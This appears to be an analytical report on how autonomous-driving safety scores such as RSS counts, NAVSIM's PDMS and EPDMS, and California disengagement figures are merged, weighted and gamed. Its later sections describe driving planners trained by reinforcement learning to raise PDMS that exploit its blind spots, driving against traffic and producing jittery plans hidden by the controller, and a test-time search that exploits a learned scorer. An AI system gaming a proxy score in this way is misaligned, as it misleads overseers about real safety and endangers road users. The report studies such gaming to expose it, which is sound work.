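A count of dangerous situations can penalise a vehicle for what others do. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) labels each situation "RSS-safe" or "RSS-dangerous" according to the distances involved. If another driver cuts in 20 m ahead, the situation can become RSS-dangerous although the automated vehicle has done nothing wrong. Even if the automated vehicle then follows RSS exactly by braking in time, the count still goes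 up by one. A fair score would have to record how the situation arose and whether the vehicle responded properly.

The count also ignores how long each violation lasts. In the example at 20 m/s with a safe distance of 56.5 m, a car that follows at 40 m for an hour has one violation. A more careful car, whose gap swings from 57 to 56 m and back every ten seconds, has 360. If the developer raises the follower's assumed braking from 4 to 6 m/s², neither car has any violations. A violation count therefore means little unless the developer publishes the parameters with it.

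Hasuo describes a score that keeps more information, the margin by which the vehicle meets or misses the safe distance. At 40 m, the margin is −16.5 m with the first braking value and +3.7 m with the second. A negative margin also gives an impact speed. If the leader brakes as hard as RSS allows and has stopped by the time of impact, a follower that is s metres short of the safe distance hits it at √(2bs), where b is the follower's braking rate. For a shortfall of 16.5 m and braking of 4 m/s², that is 11.5 m/s, or 41 km/h.

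The margin does not show how likely the leader is to brake that hard. The same −16.5 m could describe a car behind a lorry on an empty motorway or one behind a taxi whose driver is looking for a passenger. Averaging margins over a journey can also hide a violation, and the RSS proof requires the vehicle to comply at every moment. A vehicle that kept 10 m more than the safe distance for 59 minutes and 30 m less than it for one minute would have an average margin of more than 9 m, but the proof would not cover that minute.

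## How several measures are merged into one score

A developer usually compares two planners on several measures, and often neither planner is better on all of them. One may keep larger gaps while the other gets further along its route and brakes more smoothly. To rank them, the developer has to merge the measures into a composite score, and the merging method determines which faults remain visible.

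### Four ways of merging

Suppose an evaluator scores two driving plans from 0 to 1 on clearance, progress and comfort. Plan A drives much too close to other cars, but briskly and smoothly, so it gets 0.2, 1 and 1. Plan B gets 0.7 on all three.

A weighted sum multiplies each mark by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights that add up to 1, A scores 0.73 and B scores 0.70. A scores higher because its progress and comfort make up for its poor clearance. Every weighted sum lets a gain in one mark offset a loss in another, and the weights determine how large the gain must be.

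If the evaluator multiplies the marks instead, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.34. Engineers often multiply by pass-or-fail components, called gates, so that one failure sets the whole score to 0. A car that leaves the road then scores 0 whether or not it also hits a pedestrian.

A third method keeps only the worst mark, which is 0.2 for A and 0.7 for B. Good marks can't compensate for a bad one, but a plan with 0.2 for everything would tie with A. When all components are pass-or-fail, the worst mark equals the product. The success rate in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, works this way. According to *DriveDPO* (2025), a drive succeeds only if the car reaches its destination in time without a traffic violation, so one violation counts the same as ten.

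The evaluator can also estimate the probability of harm. If a plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting another car and an independent 1 in 500 chance of leaving the road, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999 × 0.998, or about 3 in 1,000. This number has a meaning outside the benchmark, but a scratched bumper counts the same as a death unless the evaluator also multiplies each probability by the severity of the harm. One bad estimate can also make the total badly wrong. If the true chance of leaving the road is 1 in 50, the total is too low by a factor of seven, even if the collision estimate is accurate.

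### The NAVSIM score

NAVSIM is a public benchmark for planners that work from camera images and other sensor data. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) built it from recordings of real traffic. The planner receives up to 1.5 seconds of a recording and outputs a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the ego vehicle along this path in steps of 0.1 seconds, while other road users move as they did in the recording. The test is open-loop because the planner cannot respond to the results of its own actions.

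The benchmark's composite score is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS). Its name comes from a rule-based planner that uses the same kind of formula to choose among its own candidate paths:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

| Component | Role | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | gate | 0 for hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 for hitting a static object, otherwise 1 |
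| Drivable area compliance (DAC) | gate | 0 if the vehicle leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 |
| Ego progress (EP) | weight 5 | distance along the route as a share of a reference distance, from 0 to 1 |
| Time-to-collision (TTC) | weight 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Comfort (C) | weight 2 | 1 if acceleration and jerk (how fast the acceleration changes) stay within fixed limits, otherwise 0 |

The reference distance for progress comes from PDM-Closed, a version of the rule-based planner that searches for a path without collisions. The collision gate ignores some crashes, such as those that happen while the ego vehicle is stationary and certain rear-end collisions into it. It does this because the recorded cars can't react, so one may drive into an ego vehicle that is going slower than the original driver did.

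At every step, the evaluator calculates TTC by projecting the ego vehicle forward at constant speed and heading. If TTC falls below a fixed threshold at any step, the TTC component is 0 for the whole scene. The worst step therefore determines the component's value, which then enters a weighted sum with the other components. A plan that falls just below the threshold for a tenth of a second gets the same 0 as one that stays far below it for four seconds.

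A plan that passes both gates and the comfort check scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12, or 0.58, if it makes full progress but fails the TTC check. It gets the same score if it makes no progress but passes the TTC check, so the total doesn't distinguish a car that stood still from one that nearly hit something.

The comfort term can give the more dangerous plan the higher score. Suppose a car can keep its TTC above the threshold only by braking hard, which fails the comfort check and limits it to 30% of the reference distance. It scores (1.5 + 5 + 0)/12, or 0.54. If it instead drives on, making full progress but failing the TTC check, it scores 0.58, provided that it doesn't collide. With these weights, braking hard scores higher only if the car still covers more than 40% of the reference distance.

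### Averaging over scenes

The evaluator calculates PDMS for each scene and then averages the results over navtest, a set of about 12,000 test scenes. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *S²Planner*, warn against averaging the components first and then applying the formula. For a simple baseline that holds its speed and heading, that method would give 17.9 on the 0–100 scale used in benchmark tables, but the actual PDMS is 20.6. One reason for such gaps is that a scene that fails both gates counts as a single zero, and the separate averages don't show how often the two failures coincide.

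Averaging over scenes also weakens the gates. A crash reduces the score for its own scene to zero, but good scores in other scenes can make up for it. A planner that crashes in one of 100 scenes and is perfect in the other 99 averages 0.99. It ranks above a planner that never crashes but covers only 95% of the reference distance in every scene, which averages 0.98. For a planner that usually scores 0.95, one more crash per 100 scenes lowers the average by slightly less than 0.01. The planner can make up that loss by raising its progress by 2.3 percentage points in the other 99 scenes.

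In published results, nearly equal PDMS values can hide trades of this kind. *VAULT* (Xing, Ke and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of a planner, two of which had PDMS values of 93.9 and 93.8. The lower-scoring version made more progress (93.0 against 91.8), but it failed the TTC check in 5.3% of scenes instead of 4.1%, and its collision component was 98.3 instead of 98.7.

A large safety improvement can also raise the score only slightly. *FPD-Drive* (2026) describes a change in training that reduced the share of scenes with a zero on either gate from 1.91% to 1.35%, or by about 70 scenes. PDMS rose only from 94.7 to 94.9. If each of those 70 scenes had then scored 95 out of 100, the average would have risen by about 0.5. Either those scenes still scored poorly or other scenes became slightly worse, and the total doesn't show which.

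### What NAVSIM-v2 added

PDMS ignores red lights and some other traffic rules, as Dauner and colleagues acknowledge. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, presented a second version of the benchmark with an extended score, EPDMS:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

Driving direction compliance (DDC) is a gate against driving on the wrong side. According to *FPD-Drive*, it is 1 if the car travels less than 2 m against the lane direction within one second, 0.5 for 2 to 6 m and 0 for more than 6 m. Traffic light compliance (TLC) is 0 if the car crosses a stop line at a red light. Lane keeping (LK) penalises a car that stays more than 0.5 m from the centre of its lane over a two-second window. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains that the evaluator switches this check off at intersections because the mapped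 centre lines there may be unreliable.

Two new checks replace the old comfort term. History comfort (HC) includes the recorded motion before the plan begins, so a jolt at the transition counts against the planner. Extended comfort (EC) compares plans made half a second apart and penalises a planner whose plans keep changing.

These additions reduce the penalty for a near miss. A plan that fails only the TTC check scores 7/12, or 0.58, in the first version and 11/16, or 0.69, in the second. The penalty also varies between scenes. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) notes that when the evaluator can't compute extended comfort, it drops that term and rescales the remaining weights. The same plan then scores 9/14, or 0.64.

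The second version also filters out a planner's violation if the human driver in the recording failed the same check, by setting that component to 1 (*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster*, 2026). Cao and colleagues wanted to avoid penalising planners for labelling errors or for sensible manoeuvres, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. But if the human driver followed another car too closely and failed the TTC check, a planner that follows even more closely will pass it. Cao and colleagues accept that the filter could conceal important failures, since human driving isn't always safe.

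How the filter works affects the results a lot. Xing and colleagues scored the same planner at 88.3 with the original evaluator and 91.2 with a corrected one that filters differently. They say extended comfort is exempt from the filter, whereas *Latent-WAM++* says the official filter covers every component.

The official test set, navhard, has two stages. The planner first plans from a recorded scene, then plans again from artificial camera views at several places near where the human driver ended up after four seconds. The evaluator averages the second-stage scores, giving most weight to the places closest to where the first plan would have taken the car. It then multiplies this average by the first-stage score. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.54, whereas their mean would be 0.75. This partly explains why navhard scores are much lower than navtest scores.

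Cao and colleagues chose multiplication after testing it against the mean and a mixture of the two on 83 planners. The product agreed best with scores from nuPlan, which simulates closed-loop driving, where a planner's actions change its later inputs. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. However, nuPlan's score is itself a composite with similar components, and PDMS began as a faster version of it. The test therefore shows that one composite predicts another, and Cao and colleagues do not claim a correlation with real-world driving. They also left out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort because nuPlan's closed-loop tests don't support them.

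### Leading planners in late 2026

The table shows some of the highest scores that developers reported in 2026, with the human drivers from the recordings for comparison.

| Planner | PDMS, navtest | EPDMS, navtest | EPDMS, navhard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPD-Drive-Pro | 95.5 | – | 58.1 |
| DriveZero-Scale | 95.3 | – | 56.8 |
| VAULT | 94.6 | 91.2 | – |
| PlanWAM | 93.8 | 90.9 | – |
| Human driver | 94.8 | 94.5 | – |

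The DriveZero-Scale figures come from the comparison in *FPD-Drive*, and the PlanWAM figures come from *PLANWAM* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). On the first version, the two leaders outscore the human drivers because they make more progress, even though they have more collisions. Cao and colleagues discourage using the scores in the middle column, because computing the extended score on navtest leaves out the second stage.

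In March 2026, PDM-Closed led the navhard leaderboard with 56.6. Unlike the planners in the table, it receives the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images. It scored 100 for progress, as expected, since the benchmark measures progress against PDM-Closed's own path (*FlowR2A*, 2026). Its extended comfort was only 36 in the first stage and 30 in the second, so it led the ranking despite failing that check in most scenes.

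Small differences between top scores may come from chance in training. Dauner and colleagues trained one planner three times with different random starting values and got 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4. That is a spread of 1.1 points, while the two leaders on the first version were 0.2 points apart. Xing and colleagues found a spread of only 0.08 over five runs, so the problem varies between planners. The choice of which saved version of a planner to report can also inflate its score. Lu, Zhou and colleagues chose theirs based on test set results, so they call their score of 88.03 exploratory.

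### Where the weights come from

Dauner and colleagues took the weights of 5, 5 and 2 from PDM-Closed and a 2023 planning competition based on nuPlan. They call the choice reasonable but offer no injury data to support it. Cao and colleagues kept both weights of 5 and gave each of the three smaller terms a weight of 2, also without reference to injuries.

Weights based on injuries would reflect how often each failure leads to harm and how severe that harm is. They would probably differ between crashes that NAVSIM scores the same. Teoh and colleagues found that head-on crashes are serious much more often than sideswipes, but NAVSIM's collision gate gives both a 0. Injury data would not show how much weight to give progress, because arriving late injures nobody, so someone would still have to decide how much delay is acceptable to avoid a given risk.

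Dauner and colleagues offer weak evidence that the weights matter little. They report that the top three entries in their 2024 competition kept their places when all three terms had equal weight. But progress and TTC already had equal weights, so the change affected only the importance of comfort, and nearly every planner they benchmarked had an almost perfect comfort score. The test did not vary the weight of progress relative to safety margins.

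Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose two planners always pass both gates and the comfort check. A cautious one makes 80% progress and never fails the TTC check, while a faster one makes 95% progress and fails it in 10% of scenes. Under the official weights, the cautious planner scores 0.917 and the faster one 0.938. Raising the TTC weight from 5 to 10 changes the scores to 0.941 and 0.926, which puts the cautious planner ahead. The order changes at a TTC weight of 7.5, and the benchmark provides no basis for deciding whether the weight should be above or below that value.

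### The case for merging

The main argument for a composite score is that people often have to choose between planners, and choosing requires a ranking. The 2024 competition, for example, had to pick a winner from 463 entries by 143 teams. Without a merged score, one planner is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. This is seldom the case among the leading planners. FPD-Drive-Pro, which is FPD-Drive trained on more data, beats FPD-Drive on progress, comfort and collisions but does worse on TTC and staying on the road.

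A planner faces the same problem while driving. FPD-Drive generates 64 candidate paths for each scene and VAULT generates 1,024, but the car can follow only one. The rule-based planner behind PDMS simulates its candidates and, as *DriveFuture* (2026) describes, takes the one with the highest score. An engineer who wrote down no weights would still have to build in some rule for choosing, and others would find that rule harder to check than a published formula.

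This argument supports ranking planners, but it doesn't show that the ranking should come from this formula. Dauner and colleagues publish the components alongside the total and expect that other ways of merging them may be needed. One alternative is to rank planners by collisions first and use progress only to break ties. No amount of progress could then make up for a crash. But a single extra collision in 12,000 scenes would outweigh any difference in progress, and a planner that never moved the car would rank near the top.

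## What happens when a safety score becomes the target

Developers use scores such as PDMS to compare finished planners, but some now also train planners to raise the score, and others have planners search for the highest-scoring path while the car is driving. Both of these newer uses change the plans being scored, so a score that ranked earlier planners well may rank the new ones badly. Gaming a score means raising it without improving what it stands for. A company can do this deliberately, for example by choosing easy roads for its tests, but a training algorithm can also do it without anyone intending it.

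### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and each has an equivalent in driving.

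The regressional variant comes from errors in the measure, because anyone who picks the highest scorer also picks favourable errors. Suppose the true quality of planners has a standard deviation of 1 point, and luck in training adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both are normally distributed, quality accounts for 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the variance in scores. A planner that scores 5 points above average is then expected to be only 4 points better than the average planner. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but choosing the top scorer still helps.

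In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its usual link to the goal no longer holds. Human drivers who seldom brake hard may well be more attentive than others, but a planner that never brakes hard is outside the human range and may be failing to brake for obstacles.

The causal variant occurs when someone changes the measure directly. A developer who limits a car's braking to 3 m/s² will eliminate hard-braking events, but the car will hit things it could have avoided by braking harder.

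The adversarial variant involves other people with their own goals. If a regulator publishes how often safety drivers take over from the software, a company can lower its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

Optimising a poor measure can stop improving the goal it stands for, or even make it worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a model, M = G + ξ, in which the measure M is the goal G plus a random error ξ. This effect is very weak if the errors are normally distributed. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, so that extreme errors are more common than extreme values of G, M and G are negatively correlated among the highest values of M. A driving score could have errors like this if it were usually about right but occasionally gave a terrible plan full marks. An algorithm that searched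 through millions of plans would keep finding those terrible plans.

### Misdesigned rewards

Driving researchers studied this problem before the NAVSIM benchmark existed. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a collaboration between Bosch and the University of Texas at Austin, examined the reward functions in published work on automated driving. A reward function gives a system points for what it does. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system over many trials so that it earns more points.

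A sensible-looking reward can encourage reckless driving. Suppose a planner earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 points for a crash. A careful drive of 1,000 m earns 1,000 points. A reckless drive covers 1,200 m in the same time but has a 50% chance of ending in a crash, so it earns 1,150 points on average. A planner trained to maximise this reward will learn to drive recklessly.

If the planner earns 1 point per metre, a crash penalty of K points deters it from accepting a crash probability p for 200 m of extra progress only if K is greater than 200/p. For a crash probability of 1 in 1,000, K has to exceed 200,000. If a developer chooses a penalty of 100 because it looks large next to 1, a crash lowers the score only as much as driving 100 m raises it.

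### Three places where a score loses information

PDMS avoids that mistake by setting a scene's score to zero after a collision with another road user. But developers now also use PDMS as a reward, and *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects the planners. It splits scoring into steps: a simulated controller carries out the plan, the evaluator measures the resulting motion and converts the measurements into component marks, and the formula combines the marks. At each step, two very different plans can become indistinguishable.

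The first blind spot is that PDMS gives no weight to whether a car drives on the correct side of the road, although NAVSIM computes this. To test the effect, the researchers built 42 pairs of paths in 37 difficult scenes. One path in each pair followed the centre line of the route, and the other ran 1.75 or 3.5 m to the side at the same speeds. Both stayed on drivable road, caused no collision, and got identical marks for time-to-collision (TTC) and comfort. The wrong-way paths went an average of 8.80 m against the direction of traffic, yet their average score differed from that of the centre-line paths by only 0.00002. If driving direction had been a gate, as it is in NAVSIM-v2, the wrong-way paths would have scored 0.80 lower.

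The second blind spot is thresholding, because the comfort check registers only whether a limit is exceeded. Only 410 of the 291,504 evaluations (0.14%) failed it. One of its six limits can't be exceeded, because the simulated car's sideways acceleration is always zero. In the difficult scenes, the quantity closest to its limit averaged about a third of that limit, both for human drivers and for two versions of a planner called DiffusionDrive. The ride could therefore become much rougher without affecting the score.

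Thresholds also produce ties between paths. The newer DiffusionDrive generates 800 candidate paths per scene, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several of them shared the highest PDMS. The average tie included 147 paths. Zhu and colleagues measured heading jitter, which adds up how much the turning changes from one step of a four-second plan to the next. Within these ties, jitter ranged from about 0.4 to 7.3 radians, so smooth and erratic paths got the same score.

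Replacing the pass-or-fail comfort check with a continuous one would help only partly. Under the three continuous versions the researchers tried, the newer DiffusionDrive kept 65% to 98% of its lead over the older one.

The third blind spot is jitter in the planned path. Before NAVSIM scores a plan, a tracking controller works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow it. The controller can't follow abrupt changes exactly, so it smooths them out. When the researchers smoothed the newer DiffusionDrive's paths themselves, they removed 70% to 74% of the jitter but changed the average score by less than 0.01. In one scene, its plan swung visibly from side to side and still scored 0.979, while the human driver scored 0.878.

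A developer can fairly reply that passengers feel the car's motion, not its plan. Zhu and colleagues accept that the benchmark isn't at fault when a controller makes a planner work well. But the planner may then come to depend on the controller it was trained with.

### Planners before and after training for the score

These tests show what the score can miss. Zhu and colleagues compared released versions of the same planners to find out what training does in practice. The earlier version of each planner had learned to imitate human drivers, and the later one had gone through reinforcement learning with PDMS or a similar reward. For DiffusionDrive, the comparison is between two public releases. The table gives average results on navtest, and its last column shows the largest distance between the planned path and the one the simulated car drove.

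| Planner | PDMS | Driving direction | Heading jitter (radians) | Distance from plan (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.58 → 0.89 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.58 → 0.98 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.56 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.58 → 1.24 |
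| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.75 |

All five planners scored higher after training. However, DiffusionDrive and both sizes of ReCogDrive got worse on driving direction, and their jitter more than doubled. ReCogDrive-2B's drop on driving direction is equivalent to about 160 more complete failures among 12,000 scenes. The peak acceleration in its plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the controller filtered out most of the increase, so the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

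Training made ReCogDrive-2B worse at some things the score does not measure, but it also brought real improvements in what the score rewards. In the first stage of navhard, NAVSIM's set of difficult scenes, the planner's mark for staying on the road rose from 0.827 to 0.907.

NoRD is the counterexample, because its driving direction and jitter improved along with its score, and its distance from the plan hardly changed. It started from a much lower score, which left more room for improvements of every kind. It also chooses from a fixed list of paths taken from human driving, so it can't produce an erratic one. Zhu and colleagues mention the list as a possible protection but haven't tested this, which would require training NoRD with and without the list.

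PDMS recorded part of NoRD's safety improvement as progress. NoRD's progress score rose by 0.091, although its plans became slightly slower and shorter. PDMS counts progress as zero in any scene where the car fails a gate, so average progress equals the share of scenes that pass the gates times the average progress in those scenes. That share rose from 81.7% to 92.3% because NoRD crashed and left the road less often, while average progress in the passing scenes stayed at 0.85.

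Scoring more kinds of behaviour reduced some of the gains. When the researchers rescored the same plans with NAVSIM-v2's formula, ReCogDrive-2B's improvement fell from 0.042 to 0.019, and DiffusionDrive's fell to 0.003, which chance could explain. In the full two-stage test, ReCogDrive-2B's score fell from 0.278 to 0.270, which chance could also explain. Its score for keeping consecutive plans consistent fell from 0.764 to 0.329 in the first stage. NoRD's overall score still rose, from 0.178 to 0.257.

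### The same planners with a different way of executing plans

If training adapts a planner to one controller, the planner could lose its advantage with another. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 288 closed-loop scenes, chosen because an earlier planner had failed in them. In each four-second test, the planner received new camera images and replanned every half second. Other vehicles followed their recorded paths.

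The researchers executed the plans in two ways. In one, NAVSIM's tracking controller steered a simulated car along each plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly to the position the plan specified for half a second later. Nothing else differed, and each planner's first plan was identical under both methods. The table shows the change in average PDMS between the imitation-trained version and the version trained for the score.

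| Planner | With the tracking controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |

For three of the four planners, training helped under one method and hurt under the other. Qwen-Drive had the largest reversal, although its jitter had risen only slightly in the earlier comparison. With the controller, the number of scenes in which it left the road fell from 66 to 27 after training, but with playback the number rose from 26 to 111.

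An earlier set of playback runs shows how Qwen-Drive's failures developed. After training, 83% of its plans had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But the car carried out only the first half second of each plan, and the next plan usually set a higher speed than the previous one had set for the same moment. In 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan raised the speed in this way, compared with one scene before training. In one of those 196 scenes, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road at a junction.

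The effect depends on repeated planning. When the researchers kept the trained Qwen-Drive's first plan for the whole test, switching from the controller to playback changed its score by only −0.005. They have not identified which feature of the plans the controller suppresses, and they do not claim that training favoured erratic plans because the controller hid their faults. The tests are also short, the scenes are unusually difficult and the other traffic doesn't react.

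Playback is the less realistic method because a real car can't jump to a requested position, so the trained planners may still drive better than the originals in a real car. But Qwen-Drive's gain of 0.136 comes from the planner and the controller together, so a developer who uses a different controller has to measure it again.

### Searching for a higher score while driving

*Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) presents TOAD, a method that searches for new paths while the car is driving, rather than only choosing among a planner's candidates. It starts from the planner's preferred path, creates 64 variations by changing the acceleration and turning, and keeps the eight that score best. It then creates 64 more around those eight and repeats the process, usually for five rounds.

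The car can't calculate the benchmark score because the score depends on where other road users will go. The search instead uses a scorer, a neural network trained to predict the score. It therefore optimises a prediction of the score, which is a proxy for safety, and the result depends heavily on the scorer.

When the search used the scorer from a planner called DrivoR, it raised DrivoR's own EPDMS on navhard from 54.6 to 56.3 and that of a weaker planner, iPad, from 34.7 to 49.8. When it used the scorer from another planner, GTRS-A, DrivoR's EPDMS fell from 54.6 to 24.7. Xu and colleagues think this happened because GTRS-A's scorer learned only from a fixed list of paths, whereas DrivoR's learned from paths that a planner had generated freely.

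Results for a third planner, Hydra-MDP, support this explanation, because its candidates come from the same list as GTRS-A's. When GTRS-A's scorer was used only to choose among those candidates, Hydra-MDP's result fell only slightly, from 40.9 to 40.3. When the search went beyond the list, the result fell to 38.1. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because the scorer worked on familiar paths and the search moved away from them.

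Two safeguards prevented the collapse. The search stopped early if the scorer's confidence dropped, and the car used the new path only if the planner's own scorer also preferred it. With both in place, DrivoR scored 54.2 instead of 24.7 when the search used GTRS-A's scorer. Without any search, it scores slightly higher, at 54.6.

More searching can also make a good scorer less useful. In tests on a separate set of scenes, iPad's results were best after five rounds of searching and then declined. Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect in the path with the highest predicted score, before TOAD applied its own checks. After one round, that path's PDMS on the difficult scenes was 0.008 higher, but its driving-direction score had fallen from 0.94 to 0.91. The direction score rose very slightly in a version of TOAD whose target included direction, but that version differed in other ways too,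 so the comparison is only suggestive.

TOAD's gains did carry over to some other tests. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic images, it improved DrivoR's driving score on three of four datasets, with the largest rise from 39.7 to 49.9. On the fourth, the score fell from 44.2 to 42.8 because the car drove more cautiously and completed less of its route. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, TOAD also improved DrivoR under both execution methods, by 0.073 with the controller and 0.093 with playback. TOAD penalises uncomfortable paths and paths far from the planner's original choice, and these penalties may explain why its search did no harm in those tests.

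### Do NAVSIM scores predict closed-loop driving?

The comparisons so far are between versions of one planner. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked whether different planners that score well in NAVSIM also drive well in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark where other vehicles react to the ego vehicle. They collected published results for 15 planners, but only eight had complete results for both benchmarks.

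PDMS and Bench2Drive's driving score had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean that both ranked the planners identically. An older open-loop measure, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, had no clear relation to closed-loop results in a separate set of seven planners. By this test, NAVSIM is a large improvement over the older measure.

However, the weakest planners account for much of the agreement. The three with the lowest PDMS also have the three lowest driving scores, in the same order. Among the other five, the correlation is only 0.6. Five planners are too few to measure it precisely, but the regressional variant of Goodhart's law predicts a weaker link among the top scorers. That matters because developers are choosing between the top scorers.

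SafeDrive is the clearest exception. It has the best scores of all eight planners for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe TTC. It ranks third on PDMS but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues argue that it drives too cautiously for Bench2Drive, which multiplies the driving score by 0.7 each time a car is too slow.

The paper's own data fit this explanation poorly. SafeDrive makes more progress in NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, yet both beat it in Bench2Drive, by 9 and 7 points. These gaps are larger than the roughly 5 points by which one planner's result varies between runs. According to the paper, Bench2Drive also has two sets of rules, and the set used for this comparison reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the driving score, so the penalty for slow driving can't account for SafeDrive's fall. SafeDrive may still get stuck in traffic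 or run out of time, but the published scores don't show whether it does.

Across the eight planners, the progress mark correlated more strongly with the driving score (0.83) than the collision mark did (0.45). The collision marks all lie between 97.8 and 99.5, so they barely distinguish the planners, while the progress marks range from 78.7 to 91.3. Bench2Drive's driving score also starts from the share of the route that the car completes, which directly rewards progress. The correlations therefore don't show that collisions matter less than progress.

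### Disengagements and easy miles

Companies can optimize for a published number, much as a planner optimizes for a reward. From 2014, California required companies testing automated vehicles to report how far the vehicles drove each year and how often a safety driver took control or the software handed over to a person. The press ranked companies by miles per disengagement, which is the distance driven divided by the number of these events.

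Waymo (2019) announced that it had driven 11,017 miles per disengagement in 2018, twice as far as the year before. For 2019, Claims Journal (2020) reported 13,219 miles for Waymo and 12,221 for Cruise, its rival at General Motors. The Robot Report (2021) described the two companies as the leaders for 2020, with 29,945 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 28,520 for Cruise.

That lead is based on very few events. Waymo drove just under 629,000 miles in California in 2020 and Cruise more than 770,000, so their rates work out to about 21 disengagements for Waymo and 27 for Cruise. Chance alone would typically change counts of this size by about a fifth from year to year. The two rates differed by 5%, so chance could easily have reversed the ranking.

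A company can raise its miles per disengagement without improving the car, for example by choosing easier roads. Suppose a car needs help once per 1,000 miles in the city and once per 20,000 miles on motorways. If the company drives 100,000 miles, half in the city and half on motorways, it would average 52.5 disengagements, or one per 1,900 miles. If it drives 90% of those miles on motorways, it would average 14.5, or one per 6,900 miles, which more than triples the figure.

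Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, claimed that the reporting requirement led companies to test and give demonstrations in easier places, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Vogt had an interest in saying so. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) notes that Cruise liked to stress how complex its own roads were.

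A company can also improve its score by counting fewer takeovers. *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* argues that teams differ too much in what they classify as a disengagement. Even the state's own documents describe the reporting rule differently. The California State Assembly's background paper for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), limits it to failures of the technology and takeovers needed for safety. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that the old rule covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that followed the narrower reading would report fewer events than an equally safe competitor that followed the broader one.

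The most dangerous way to lower a count of driver takeovers is to tell safety drivers to intervene later. A cautious driver who takes over at the first doubt adds to the count, while one who waits to see whether the software handles the situation may add nothing. Careful testing therefore gives a company a worse score, and delayed takeovers put the public at risk.

The differences in classification and the incentives are documented, but deliberate gaming is only suspected. Choosing easier roads can also be a sensible way to start a test programme, and readers can't tell from a mileage table alone why a company drove where it did.

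The companies rejected the measure. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, an article by the law firm Fenwick, Waymo said that it "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, although Waymo had publicised its own improving figures in 2019. The regulator, the California DMV, now largely agrees, warning in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also exclude private roads, other states and simulation, so a company could do its hardest testing where takeovers didn't count.

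### What California will count instead

In April 2026 California adopted rules that drop disengagement reports, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions take effect later. Companies will report miles driven, crashes, system failures that make a test driver take over, and cases in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. Companies with testing permits must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Braking counts as hard if the car decelerates at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s.

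The new list is harder to game in one respect. Precautionary takeovers no longer count against a company, so a safety driver can intervene early without harming its figures. But the company now has to judge whether a system failure caused the takeover, and it is less clear what counts as a failure when the software works as designed but chooses a dangerous gap in traffic.

Like any threshold, the braking rule treats nearly identical cases differently. A car that brakes at 5.1 m/s² from 20 m/s stops in 39.2 m and creates a report, while one that brakes at 4.9 m/s² stops in 40.8 m and doesn't. A developer could therefore avoid most reports by limiting braking to 4.9 m/s² whenever there seemed to be room for the extra 1.6 m. That would be harmless on an empty road but dangerous if the software misjudged the distance to a pedestrian.

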